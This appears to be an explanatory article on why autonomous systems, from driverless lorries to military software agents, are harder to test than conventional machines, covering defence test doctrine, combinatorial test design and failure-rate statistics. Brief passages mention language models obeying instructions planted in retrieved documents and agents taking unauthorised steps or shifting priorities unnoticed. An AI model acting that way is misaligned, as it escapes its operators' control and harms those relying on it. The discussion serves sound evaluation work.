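# Testing and Evaluating Autonomous Systems: Why It Is Harder Than Testing Conventional Systems

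## What is test and evaluation, and what makes a system autonomous?

Engineers use test and evaluation to find out how a machine behaves before people depend on it. They test the machine by running it, or a part of it, under stated conditions and recording what happens, then evaluate it by judging the records against stated criteria. Cars, aircraft, medical devices and weapons all go through some version of this. An autonomous system is one that interprets its situation and selects its own actions within a task, without a person in continuous control. Examples include driverless taxis, some military drones, and the software agents that now do office and programming work. Test methods were developed for machines that a person operates or that follow a fixed script, and they give weaker evidence about autonomous ones.

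### From test points to a conclusion

Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) reduce test design to four steps in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, which they wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Testers first identify the tasks the system has to perform. They then choose measurable outcomes and list the conditions likely to change them. Finally, they select the test points, the particular combinations of conditions under which they will take measurements.

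Suppose an army is buying a lorry to carry supplies, with a driver at the wheel. One of its tasks is stopping, which testers measure by the stopping distance. Speed, load, slope, tyre wear and how wet the road is all affect that distance. Testers can't try every combination, so they pick a few dozen and infer the rest. If the lorry needs 30 metres to stop with half a load and 40 with a full one, an engineer can reasonably expect a distance between the two at three-quarters load.

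Most of a test programme's conclusions rest on this kind of inference. Porter and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes within which it flies safely. Test pilots fly near the edges, and engineers infer that the aircraft is safe between those points and will fail somewhere beyond them. They can infer this because they know from aerodynamics which factors affect the aircraft's performance. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from imprecise measurement or from something nobody recorded.

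The conclusion is also conditional, showing where a system performs well and where it performs badly rather than giving a simple pass or fail. Developers use the results to find faults, officials to judge whether the system is worth the money, and users to learn when they can rely on it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system, or put it into service. That decision usually belongs to someone outside the test organisation, who also weighs need, cost and schedule.

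Defence programmes divide the work into stages. Auditors set out the usual division in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress. Developmental testing gives feedback on the design, and both the manufacturer and the government do it before the first production or deployment. Operational testing is the government's job alone: it shows whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, before production reaches its full rate. For the lorry, the first might mean instrumented braking runs on a closed track, and the second a week in which ordinary soldiers drive it, loaded, at night and in convoy. The US Department of Defense encourages the two groups of testers to plan together and share data. (The department has also gone by the name Department of War since 2025, and newer manuals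 such as the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) carry that name.)

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that it does what its users need. A lorry that carries the ten tonnes in its specification passes verification, but it fails validation if the bridges on the supply route cannot bear the weight.

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an observed behaviour was correct. For stopping distance, the oracle is a figure in the specification, which the tester compares with the measured distance. The operating envelope is the declared set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, which developers of driverless cars call the operational design domain. Coverage is how much of that envelope the tests represent. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024),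 the Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires the department's operational testers to define the operational space and justify their conclusions across all of it, including the parts they did not test.

The state space is larger than the envelope. It includes every combination of inputs, internal states and circumstances the system could be in, so the contents of the machine's memory count as well as the weather. Testers can mostly ignore the state space of a lorry with a driver, because the complicated part is inside the driver's head and the army deals with that through training and a driving licence.

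### Automation, autonomy and artificial intelligence

People use the terms automation, autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI) loosely and often interchangeably. Automation is the broadest term. It means that a machine carries out some step by a fixed procedure, as an automatic gearbox does. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines a system as autonomous when people have delegated a task to it and it can operate without external control, and treats AI as one means of getting the task done. Machine learning is a branch of AI in which the behaviour comes from training on data.

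Autonomy and AI do not always occur together. A vehicle could drive itself on hand-written rules with no machine learning, a case the guidebook explicitly allows for. A program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor is AI with very little autonomy. The distinction matters to testers because they can measure an AI component on its own, for instance by its error rate, but have to judge an autonomous system by whether it accomplishes its mission.

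Even official documents differ on what counts as AI. The guidebook includes complex hand-written rules, whereas the 2024 manual contrasts conventional systems, whose logic is coded manually, with AI-enabled systems, which derive their logic from training data. The department's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Yet according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, there is still no consensus about what the term means.

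Under the directive, whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how its users intend to employ it. Porter and colleagues object that how much independence a machine should have depends on how far people can trust it in given conditions, which nobody knows until the tests are done. They also report that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's AI office, once asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI. None replied, although the center itself had counted several hundred that did. Worries about budgets or politics may explain some of the silence, but testers could not have relied on programmes to identify themselves.

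Their alternative is to describe autonomy task by task. A mine-clearing robot has to choose a path, identify which objects are mines, and disarm them. It might do the first two alone while a person controls the third. Knowing which decisions the robot makes in each task is more useful to a tester than asking whether the robot as a whole is autonomous. A machine's degree of independence can also change during a single trip, as the supply lorry's does once the driver has left.

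### Perceive, reason, select

A driverless lorry might carry its load along a road that villagers also use on foot. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a similar vehicle, which has to keep its place on the road, avoid potholes, animals and people, obey signals, cope with closures, monitor its fuel and deliver the cargo. In the guidebook's example, a trained component interprets the camera images, a rule-based planner chooses the route, and a third component combines their outputs to control the brakes, steering and signals. At roadworks, the vehicle might pull over and call a remote operator, who guides it past before it resumes driving on its own.

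*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), another IDA study, divides this decision-making into three stages: perceive, reason and select. Military writers often describe a similar cycle as observe, orient, decide, act. The stages might run as follows when a woman is walking along the verge, some way ahead of the supply vehicle.

*Perceive.* The cameras and the laser scanner produce only numbers for brightness and distance. The software has to work out from these numbers whether anything is there, how many things there are, what kind they are, and where they are relative to the edge of the road. It puts the results in the world model, the store of information that the other stages use.

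The software reasons about what its world model implies. It predicts that the woman may keep to the verge or step out to avoid a puddle, and it works out how much distance the vehicle needs to stop with this load on this surface.

*Select.* The software chooses whether to keep going, slow down, stop, steer wide, sound the horn or call the operator, weighing the risk to the woman against the delay to the cargo. The vehicle moves, the sensors deliver new numbers and the cycle starts again.

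Sparrow and colleagues chose the word "select" over "decide" because a machine has already made a series of decisions about what is in front of it by the time it picks an action. People rarely notice themselves doing the equivalent, because they simply see a woman by the road. In a machine, someone has to design every step between the raw sensor signal and the entry "pedestrian", either by writing rules or by training a neural network. Sparrow and colleagues concede that the stages are not always clearly separate in people or in some kinds of AI. A single network trained to turn camera images directly into steering commands would have no obvious boundary between perceiving and selecting. The scheme is a way to find where a decision went wrong, though it will fit some machines badly.

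Distinguishing between perception, reasoning and action selection is useful when something fails. In 2018 a test vehicle developed by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. Sparrow and colleagues, writing before the investigation had finished, used the crash to illustrate how each stage could produce the same visible result, a car that did not stop. The software might have made an error of perception, taking the pedestrian for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudging where she was relative to the roadway. It might have reasoned wrongly that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have recognised the hazard correctly and left the braking to the safety driver, because alarms of that type were so often false. That last case concerns the selection of an action, and the designers may have intended it.

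### Why anti-lock brakes are not a problem

The supply vehicle also has anti-lock brakes, which, loosely speaking, make decisions too. When a wheel is about to lock, the system releases and reapplies the brake many times faster than a driver could, without anyone's approval. Yet Sparrow and colleagues found that such brakes pose no new problem for testers. The system compares an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold and acts on the result. This still involves perception, reasoning and selection, but each has only one dimension. A tester can vary the reading across its range, check what happens on either side of the threshold, and trust the system's response at the readings between those tested. Sparrow and colleagues put the cruise control and hands-free parking of 2018 in the same class.

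The vehicle cannot use a single threshold to decide how to respond to the pedestrian on the verge. Her distance matters, but how much depends on her direction, the vehicle's speed and load, the light, the wet road and whether there is room to steer around her. The right action can change when any one of these changes, and the vehicle has several actions to choose from. Each additional input multiplies the number of combinations to test. Sparrow and colleagues expected cars to cross this divide gradually, as manufacturers added sensors, combined their readings and gave the software more control over steering, acceleration and braking. At some point exhaustive testing stops being feasible, though that point cannot be traced to any single added feature.

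Porter and colleagues make a similar point using a simpler device. A pressure-triggered landmine meets their definition of autonomy because it determines by itself whether a target is present, yet testing it requires no new methods. Testers understand its trigger well enough to predict its behaviour in conditions they never tried, and they can be certain that it will not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. A mine that combined readings from several kinds of sensor would make the same decision, but testers would know much less about what would set it off. An autopilot that holds a given speed and altitude is also easy to assess, because testers only have to check whether it holds them.

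Sparrow and colleagues look mainly at how many inputs and choices interact, while Porter and colleagues look at how well testers understand what drives the decision. On either view, a tester learns very little from the label "autonomous". A decision that depends on more things is usually harder to understand, but a short set of readable rules over many inputs may well be easier to test than an opaque trained component with only a few.

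### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the writing on this subject comes from defence, where the buyer has to know whether a system will work in unfamiliar places and against an enemy who wants it to fail. Road vehicles add experience from public traffic, including crashes that outside investigators have examined. Aviation has dealt for longer with failures too rare to appear in any practical number of trials, and Sparrow and colleagues cite flight safety and medical devices as precedents for establishing safety where exhaustive testing is impossible.

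Software agents are the newest source of autonomy. An agent is an AI model with memory, tools and a control loop around it, and it perceives files and messages where the supply vehicle perceives a road. Defence guidance has been slow to cover agents. The guidebook excludes business software and decision aids that do not physically act, and the 2024 manual does not apply to generative AI. In June 2026, however, the department launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and it promised rigorous testing throughout. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices to see what could support such a promise, and identified eight assumptions in established methods that agents weaken. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary software engineering, where testers judge a whole system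 from tests of its parts and rely on its behaviour being stable and separable enough for those tests to be informative.

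## Which assumptions of conventional testing does autonomy break?

When an army tests a supply lorry, it relies on the driver's judgement. She slows down near children, distrusts a fuel gauge that has stuck at full, and refuses to cross a bridge that looks unsafe. Testers have never had to write requirements for this behaviour, so their results describe how the lorry performs with a sensible driver. Those results support much weaker conclusions about a lorry that drives itself.

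### The operator as a hidden component

In another IDA study, *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) observe that testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety assurance, both on the test range and in the field.

Written instructions rely on the same common sense. A concept of operations describes how people will use a system and share tasks with it. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, it traditionally leaves out what its readers can infer. An order to deliver supplies to a village by noon does not include a warning against pushing through a funeral procession. The designer of a driverless vehicle has to turn that unstated knowledge into rules or training data, and the tester has to know about it to check the result.

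Operators also spend years learning to recognise and avoid the risks of their equipment. The department describes building all that knowledge into a design as a massive undertaking that moves much of the responsibility for safety from the user to the people who design, build and test the system. Operators also learn to notice when information makes no sense. If the satellite receiver places a lorry in the middle of a lake, the driver can look out of the window and see that the position is wrong. A driverless vehicle makes that check only if somebody has designed it in, and an enemy who can send false positions may exploit its absence.

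The danger is greatest during development. Haugh and colleagues expect the software to contain major bugs then, and the developers may not have chosen their final algorithms or training data. A test driver can cope with many faults in a conventional lorry, but in an autonomous one the fault may be in the software that drives it. Human operators are also an imperfect standard. The department acknowledges that accidents with its systems kill several people every year even though the operators are highly trained.

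People also find new uses for equipment. Designers intended the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for static targets such as buildings. When aircrews later needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out techniques for doing so with the same bomb. The department expects that autonomous systems will need similar adaptations, and that testers rather than operators will have to prove they work. Its example is a ground vehicle built for fully marked American roads that the army then needs in the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the left. A human driver would make that change with some care, but testers would need new evidence that the autonomous vehicle could make it.

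Programmes have usually made a reasonable guess about how operators would use a system, settled the basic design, and worked out tactics and training long afterwards. Haugh and colleagues argue that this order no longer works when the software contains some of the tactics. An army could once rely on a driver's training to decide whether to wait for an escort at a damaged bridge or look for another route. With an autonomous supply vehicle, the designers need an answer before they write the software, and the testers need it before they can judge a trial.

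### Writing down what the operator knew

Requirements for autonomous behaviour are unusually hard to write. The department gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool while avoiding other objects in its workspace, and describes two mistakes that engineers without expertise in autonomy tend to make.

Engineers may specify a robot arm's behaviour in great detail. The requirements then include "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other because the tool is an object. The engineers can replace the first rule with a list of objects to avoid, but no list will include everything somebody might later leave on the bench. Alternatively, they may delete the behavioural requirements as untestable or too vague, and keep only a statement so general that the designer cannot tell what to build.

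Either way, the tester has no usable oracle. Under the contradictory rules, the arm fails whether it picks up the tool or stays still. If the requirement is only that the arm should work safely around people, two testers could watch the same trial and disagree about whether it passed.

Better drafting would help, but requirements are hard to write partly because autonomous systems choose actions, and an action that is right in one situation may be wrong in another. Sounding the horn might clear a goat from the road but make a horse throw its rider. A complete requirement would have to state which actions are available and when each is correct, but the people writing it cannot know every situation the system will meet. Narrowing the operating conditions makes their task easier, although the department doubts that this always produces an adequate specification.

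Social behaviour is even harder to test. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a workshop for specialists in mathematical verification and in robotics, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) contrast the requirement to avoid collisions with pedestrians with the requirement to "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate". A tester can detect a collision, but whether the robot was polite depends on the country, the width of the corridor and perhaps who was carrying something. They add that testers may lack complete ground truth, which is a reliable record of the real situation to compare with the system's behaviour. They therefore want coping with uncertainty to be a requirement in its own right.

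Engineers have made more progress with narrow tasks. In one of the workshop's case studies, a spacecraft identifies a piece of debris, grasps it with a robotic arm and draws it closer. The engineers formalised 20 requirements for the existing system, including ones for collision avoidance, the correct point of contact and the force of the grip. These avoid the contradiction in the department's example by specifying where and how the arm may touch its target. When the engineers deliberately introduced faults, software that monitored the requirements during operation could detect them. Physical trials also exposed shortcomings in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. The difficulty of writing requirements therefore depends on how open-ended the task is, and it is much greater for a vehicle operating among villagers than for a robotic arm that only captures debris.

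### Eight assumptions behind a test result

Even with a good specification, testers have to infer how the system will behave in cases they did not try. To identify the assumptions behind this inference, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly from Western military organisations, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if the document showed what testers examined, at which stage and against what criterion. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test that each practice relied on, keeping only those that its description stated or directly implied.

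The eight remaining assumptions are below, with examples from the driverless supply vehicle. Some examples suppose the vehicle has extra features, such as a memory of earlier trips.

| Assumption | Why testers need it | How the supply vehicle could strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They sort situations into groups and let a few cases stand for each group. | Two pedestrians at the same distance call for different responses because one is looking at her phone. |
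| Specifiable inputs | They control what the system receives, so they can link a change in behaviour to a change in conditions. | The vehicle looks up road reports during the trip, and their content varies from day to day. |
| Fixed integration surface | They check a known set of connections to other systems. | After the trials, the army connects the vehicle to a drone that scouts the road ahead. |
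| Repeatability | Repeated runs show the usual result and how much it varies. | The vehicle pulls out a moment later than before, meets different traffic, and takes another route. |
| Evidence that stays current | Old results apply until somebody declares a change. | The vehicle remembers where it got stuck and begins to avoid similar roads. |
| Stable objectives | They judge behaviour against a goal that they set in advance. | The vehicle runs low on fuel and puts reaching a depot ahead of delivering on time. |
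| Composability | Results for the parts remain a guide to the whole. | The camera software reports a doubtful "pedestrian", and the planner treats the label as certain. |
| A supervisable system | They count on a person to prevent unacceptable behaviour. | A remote operator with several vehicles has to work out what one of them is doing before she can help. |

Richard and colleagues' examples concern software agents that assist military commanders. In one, an agent recommends moving a maintenance unit between support areas and moving another unit that is protecting the main attack. Moving the second unit an hour before the attack would leave the attacking force exposed. A standard method of selecting test cases would classify both recommendations as reassigning a unit and test only one. More tests from that category might not help much, because the category doesn't distinguish moves by their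 consequences. An agent also works through a sequence of steps, so a test that checks only whether the final answer is acceptable can miss an unauthorised action along the way.

Another agent tracks the ships and aircraft around a naval group and decides which sensors to consult. If testers simulate worse weather, the agent may consult different sensors, making it hard to tell whether the weather or the new data changed the result. A language model may also treat a sentence in a document retrieved from an outside source as an instruction, and checking the document's format will not reveal this.

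The connections between systems can also change. When another country's system joins a coalition network, it brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authority. The list of connections that testers certified is then out of date, and so is the boundary that determined what each country was responsible for.

Autonomy breaks the assumption that a test can be repeated with the same result. Each of an agent's steps becomes the starting point for the next, so a small early variation can grow into a different plan. Two groups of staff officers could give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans without either group having made a mistake. Testers would then have to measure how widely the plans vary, since they could learn little about the agent from the quality of any single plan.

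Memory also undermines older test results, but less visibly. The naval agent carries its picture from one watch to the next, including its own inferences mixed with the original observations. Its behaviour may therefore change without a change in software version, so the usual procedure doesn't trigger a new test. Testers could freeze the memory to preserve the configuration they examined, but the agent could then no longer maintain the continuous picture that was the reason for having it.

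An agent may also reorder its priorities, either as a sensible response to new intelligence or because it has misunderstood the commander's intention. Its recommendation might look the same either way, and Richard and colleagues found no standard criterion testers could use to distinguish the two cases.

The example for composability again involves the hidden operator. Three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is valid on its own, but the plans assume different positions and timings for the same forces, so the fault arises only when another agent combines them. Staff officers used to coordinate such plans by talking to each other, and those conversations served as a check, though no one had specified them as one.

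Supervision has a similar weakness. If an agent produces recommendations continuously, its speed determines how many an officer has to review. An approval rate close to 100 per cent could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that the officer has stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues suggest recording the rejections and the reasons for them, but leave the assessment of supervision to later work.

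The original test result remains true in all of these cases, because the agent did what the testers recorded. Richard and colleagues object to using that record to support a claim about the system in use. A programme could complete every required test and still have little basis for such a claim.

Their evidence for this is mainly analytical. They compared the properties of agents with the requirements of test methods and inferred where the two would conflict, but they did no empirical testing. They also interviewed a dozen specialists, whom they chose through personal relationships. The public documents they used came from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and may miss classified programmes and the informal skill of experienced testers. The analysis gives good reasons to expect the assumptions to weaken, but it cannot show by how much.

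It also excludes rule-based systems and older forms of machine learning, so applying the list to a vehicle extends the argument. If the army freezes the vehicle's software, clears its memory after each trip, fixes its priorities and allows no new connections, several of the assumptions hold about as well as they do for a conventional lorry. The vehicle still meets an open-ended variety of situations without a driver. Autonomy alone therefore weakens the assumptions of bounded behaviour and supervision, while much of the remaining difficulty comes from memory, outside information and delegation to other agents. Designers can leave out some of those features, but doing so makes the system less useful.

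### Two official lists of difficulties

Government testers have drawn up their own lists of challenges. Haugh and colleagues list ten that are either specific to autonomous systems or worse in them, taken from training materials that the Department of Defense was developing in 2018. The Institute for Defense Analyses also matched the ten to existing and possible new test methods, and its analysis became the basis of an introductory course for the department's acquisition staff in September 2019. The department's 2025 guidebook lists thirteen challenges. Most entries on both lists concern six difficulties.

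| Difficulty | Haugh and colleagues, 2018 | Department of Defense, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covering enough situations | No separate entry | Test adequacy and coverage |
| Finding out why the system acted | Instrumenting machine thinking; linking performance to behaviour; comparing the machine's internal models with reality | Black box components |
| Testing what comes from data | Checking the training data | Data |
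| Preventing harm | Safety and costly errors; exploitable vulnerabilities | Safety; exploitable vulnerabilities; ethics |
| Working with people | Concept of operations and training as part of the design; human trust | Human-autonomy teaming |
| Change and combination | Emergent behaviour; changes after fielding | Dynamic learning; mission evolution; integration and interoperability |

The grouping is approximate, since a black box component is usually also a learned one. The department says that the exact titles matter little and that other lists overlap with its own.

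Three of its entries do not fit the table: requirements, personnel and infrastructure. Requirements affect every row. Haugh and colleagues mention them under the problem of linking performance to behaviour, which they compare to working out which players are responsible for a football team's results. They blame this problem on incomplete specifications that rely on an analogy with human behaviour. Personnel and infrastructure concern the test organisations. Experienced testers may know little about autonomy, specialists in autonomy may know little about military testing, and many test ranges were built when machines were simpler. Money and training could ease those shortages without resolving any of the difficulties in the table.

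### A difference of degree or of kind?

Even conventional software has too many possible cases to test them all, so testers have always had to choose a small number of informative ones. Those tests can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain. The department says that coverage problems are not unique to autonomous systems but are far more difficult there. Porter and colleagues hold that the basic steps of test design stay the same while the standard techniques become less effective. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that many of their concerns also apply to conventional systems and become more pressing when a machine makes decisions with little oversight. If autonomy only made existing problems harder, testers would mainly need more trials and better ways of choosing them.

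Yet Farrell and colleagues also call for a "step change" in how engineers understand and apply verification, and Porter and colleagues identify a specific difference from traditional testing. Engineers testing an aircraft know which factors determine how it flies, but they may be wrong about which information a decision-making machine is using.

Porter and colleagues illustrate this with a driverless car. In many places the ground rises at the edge of the road to form a kerb or bank. A car trained and tested there might learn to detect the rise and appear to recognise the edge perfectly. On a road beside a cliff, where the ground falls away, it would drive off the edge. More trials on roads with kerbs would make the testers more confident that the car recognises road edges, without exposing the mistake.

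Experience with earlier machines is of limited help in testing autonomous systems. The same laws of aerodynamics apply from one aircraft to the next, but two driverless cars may use different information to make what looks like the same decision. A driving examiner cannot see inside a learner's head either, but can pass her after a short drive because the examiner can safely assume that she shares a great deal with other people, including an understanding that cliffs are dangerous. Porter and colleagues warn against extending that assumption to machines.

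The case for a difference in kind is therefore strong, but the difference does not exactly separate autonomous systems from conventional ones. Porter and colleagues point out that a sentinel robot that shoots enemies who come too close performs much the same task as a pressure-triggered landmine, which needs no new test methods. If testers knew how the robot identifies an enemy and judges distance, they could make many of the same inferences as they do for the mine. Some conventional software is also hard to test. The department notes that large programs can be nearly impossible to analyse fully even without machine learning.

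This matters when a programme decides how to spend its test budget. If testers know which factors drive a system's decisions, further trials across those factors will improve their estimates. Otherwise, they must first identify the factors or restrict the system to conditions very close to those they have tested.

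## How much testing would be enough?

Suppose the testers of the supply vehicle know every factor that affects its decisions, and there are only twenty, including the light, the load, the road surface and the distance to the nearest pedestrian. If each factor has just three levels, such as dry, wet and icy for the road, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. The testers would need roughly 6,600 years to try each combination once, at one trial a minute, day and night.

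A real vehicle has more factors than this, and most of them vary continuously. Each additional three-level factor triples the number of combinations. Engineers call this growth the state-space explosion. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that once the machine's memory, mission and possible actions are included, testers can never try even a representative sample of the combinations.

### Choosing a few combinations well

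Design of experiments is one of the good ways statisticians have given testers to choose from so many combinations. Every trial helps to measure the effects of several factors at once. To learn how speed, load and a wet road change a lorry's stopping distance, testers can choose two levels of each factor and run all eight combinations. Four runs are wet and four are dry, with the same mix of speeds and loads in each group, so the difference between the two averages is the effect of the wet road. The same eight runs give the effects of speed and load. With more factors, testers run a chosen fraction of the combinations and fit an equation that predicts the results of the rest.

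Combinatorial testing suits software, where the result is often a pass or a fail. Many faults appear only when two factors are at particular levels together. Testers therefore want a short list of trials, called a covering array, that includes every pair of levels for every pair of factors at least once. Five factors with three levels each have 243 combinations, but SigmaZone's *Covering Arrays*, a guide from a software vendor, gives 11 trials for covering all the pairs and 37 for all the triples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes ready-made plans in its *Covering Array Tables*.

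Twenty factors with three levels each need surprisingly few more trials than five such factors. Testers can arrange the twenty in a grid of four rows and five columns. In the first nine trials, all the factors in a row share a level, and the four rows follow a standard nine-trial plan that covers every pair of levels for four factors. In the next eleven trials, all the factors in a column share a level, and the five columns follow the 11-trial plan. Any two factors are in different rows or different columns, so at least one batch covers every pair of their levels. Twenty trials are therefore enough to cover all 1,710 pairs. Any plan needs at least nine trials, because two three-level factors have nine combinations of levels.

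This saving makes combinatorial testing an efficient way to find faults. It gives much weaker assurance about an autonomous vehicle, partly because the vehicle's mistakes may depend on more than two factors. Any three of the factors have 27 combinations, so a plan of 20 trials must miss at least seven of them. If the vehicle overlooks a pedestrian only when the sun is low, the road is wet and her coat is pale, the testers may never see it happen. They can cover combinations of three or more factors instead, but that requires more trials.

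Both methods also test only a few levels of each factor and assume that these represent the values in between. That is reasonable for stopping distance, which changes smoothly with load, but a decision can change abruptly. The vehicle might brake for a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 40, yet steer around her at 30 because one predicted path happens to look clear. Sparrow and colleagues consider the state space of such systems too complex and nonlinear for design of experiments to guarantee adequate coverage.

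The number of possible cases also grows with time, because an encounter on the road is a sequence of events. If a pedestrian can do one of three things in each second, a ten-second encounter has 59,049 possible histories, even if nothing else varies. Testers can also vary only the factors they have thought of. In Porter and colleagues' example of the car that recognises road edges by the rise of a kerb, a test plan would expose the fault only if someone had included roads where the ground falls away.

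### What a clean record proves

Testers also can't estimate a failure rate from trials chosen for variety, because those trials don't show how often each combination will occur in use. To estimate a rate, they have to draw trials at random from the conditions the vehicle will meet and count the failures.

Suppose they see none. Let p be the true probability of failure in one trial, and assume that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The probability of passing once is 1 − p, so the probability of passing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely:

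(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes a number of trials without failing, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by that number. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below three in a thousand. To support a target of one failure in a million, the testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

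The arithmetic is simple, but it rests on three demanding assumptions: the vehicle stays the same throughout, the testers notice every failure, and the trials include each situation in proportion to how often it will occur in use. A thousand clean runs on one closed track are evidence of how the vehicle performs on that track only. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that testers can satisfy the last assumption, because nobody is likely to know how often an autonomous system will encounter each situation. An enemy makes this worse by deliberately seeking out the rare situations in which the vehicle fails.

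### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drove in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives roughly 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years. The time falls in proportion to the size of the fleet, and *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) put it at six weeks for 10,000 cars.

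Even a fleet whose true fatality rate was 20 per cent below the human one would probably fail this test. It would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, and its chance of having none would be about 9 per cent. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive when some failures do occur.

| Aim, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
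|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the fleet is better, if its true rate is 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion miles in the last row would give the study 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. About 5 billion miles would be enough if the researchers accepted a 50 per cent chance. The distance depends heavily on how much better the fleet is, and rises to 215 billion miles for an improvement of 5 per cent.

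Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic because the calculations treated the human rate as fixed and known. People under-report crashes and injuries, and the fatality rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Allowing for uncertainty about human drivers would require even more miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone.

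### An older limit

Engineers had met the same obstacle in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from a NASA research centre, Butler and Finelli considered a computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single computer would run for ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait would be 114 years.

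Programmers hoped to avoid the wait by extrapolating. The failure rate falls as they correct bugs, so they can fit a curve to it and estimate the rate of the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. On that trend, the programmers would have to correct 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

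Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that rarely receive inputs. A flight-control computer receives ten or more a second, and testers also need time to decide whether each answer was right. Another idea was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions outvote a faulty one. Butler and Finelli objected that the reliability calculation depends on the versions failing independently, which nobody can establish by experiment at such low failure rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly found that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

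The problem of rare failures therefore predates autonomy. Officials have long relied on analysis as well as tests to approve dangerous equipment whose failure rate they had not observed. Sparrow and colleagues mention military systems that contain explosives, which enter service after analysts estimate the chance of a catastrophe at below one in a million or one in ten million. Analysts often know too little about an autonomous vehicle's decisions to make such an estimate, so they need test results more in the cases where those results are hardest to obtain.

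### What driverless fleets have recorded

In 2016 Google had the most experienced fleet, with 55 cars and about 1.3 million miles of autonomous driving, almost always with a trained person ready to take over. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo's regularly updated web page *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

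That is almost exactly the RAND figure for deaths, but the RAND figure applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo publishes no separate fatality comparison because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. It does compare injuries, which are far more common. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a rate 82 per cent lower. The rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated was also 82 per cent lower, and the rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 per cent lower.

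Chance cannot explain differences of this size. The injury figure corresponds to about 183 crashes, while average human drivers would have had more than a thousand over the same distance. For a count of 183, random variation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, far below the human rate. This improvement is far easier to detect than the 20 per cent improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example because it is much larger and concerns a more common kind of event.

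The larger uncertainty is in the human crash rate. Waymo takes it from police records in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes, from a national estimate, that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the rate to allow for them. The company concedes that this estimate may not fit its cities and that a confidence interval for it is hard to calculate.

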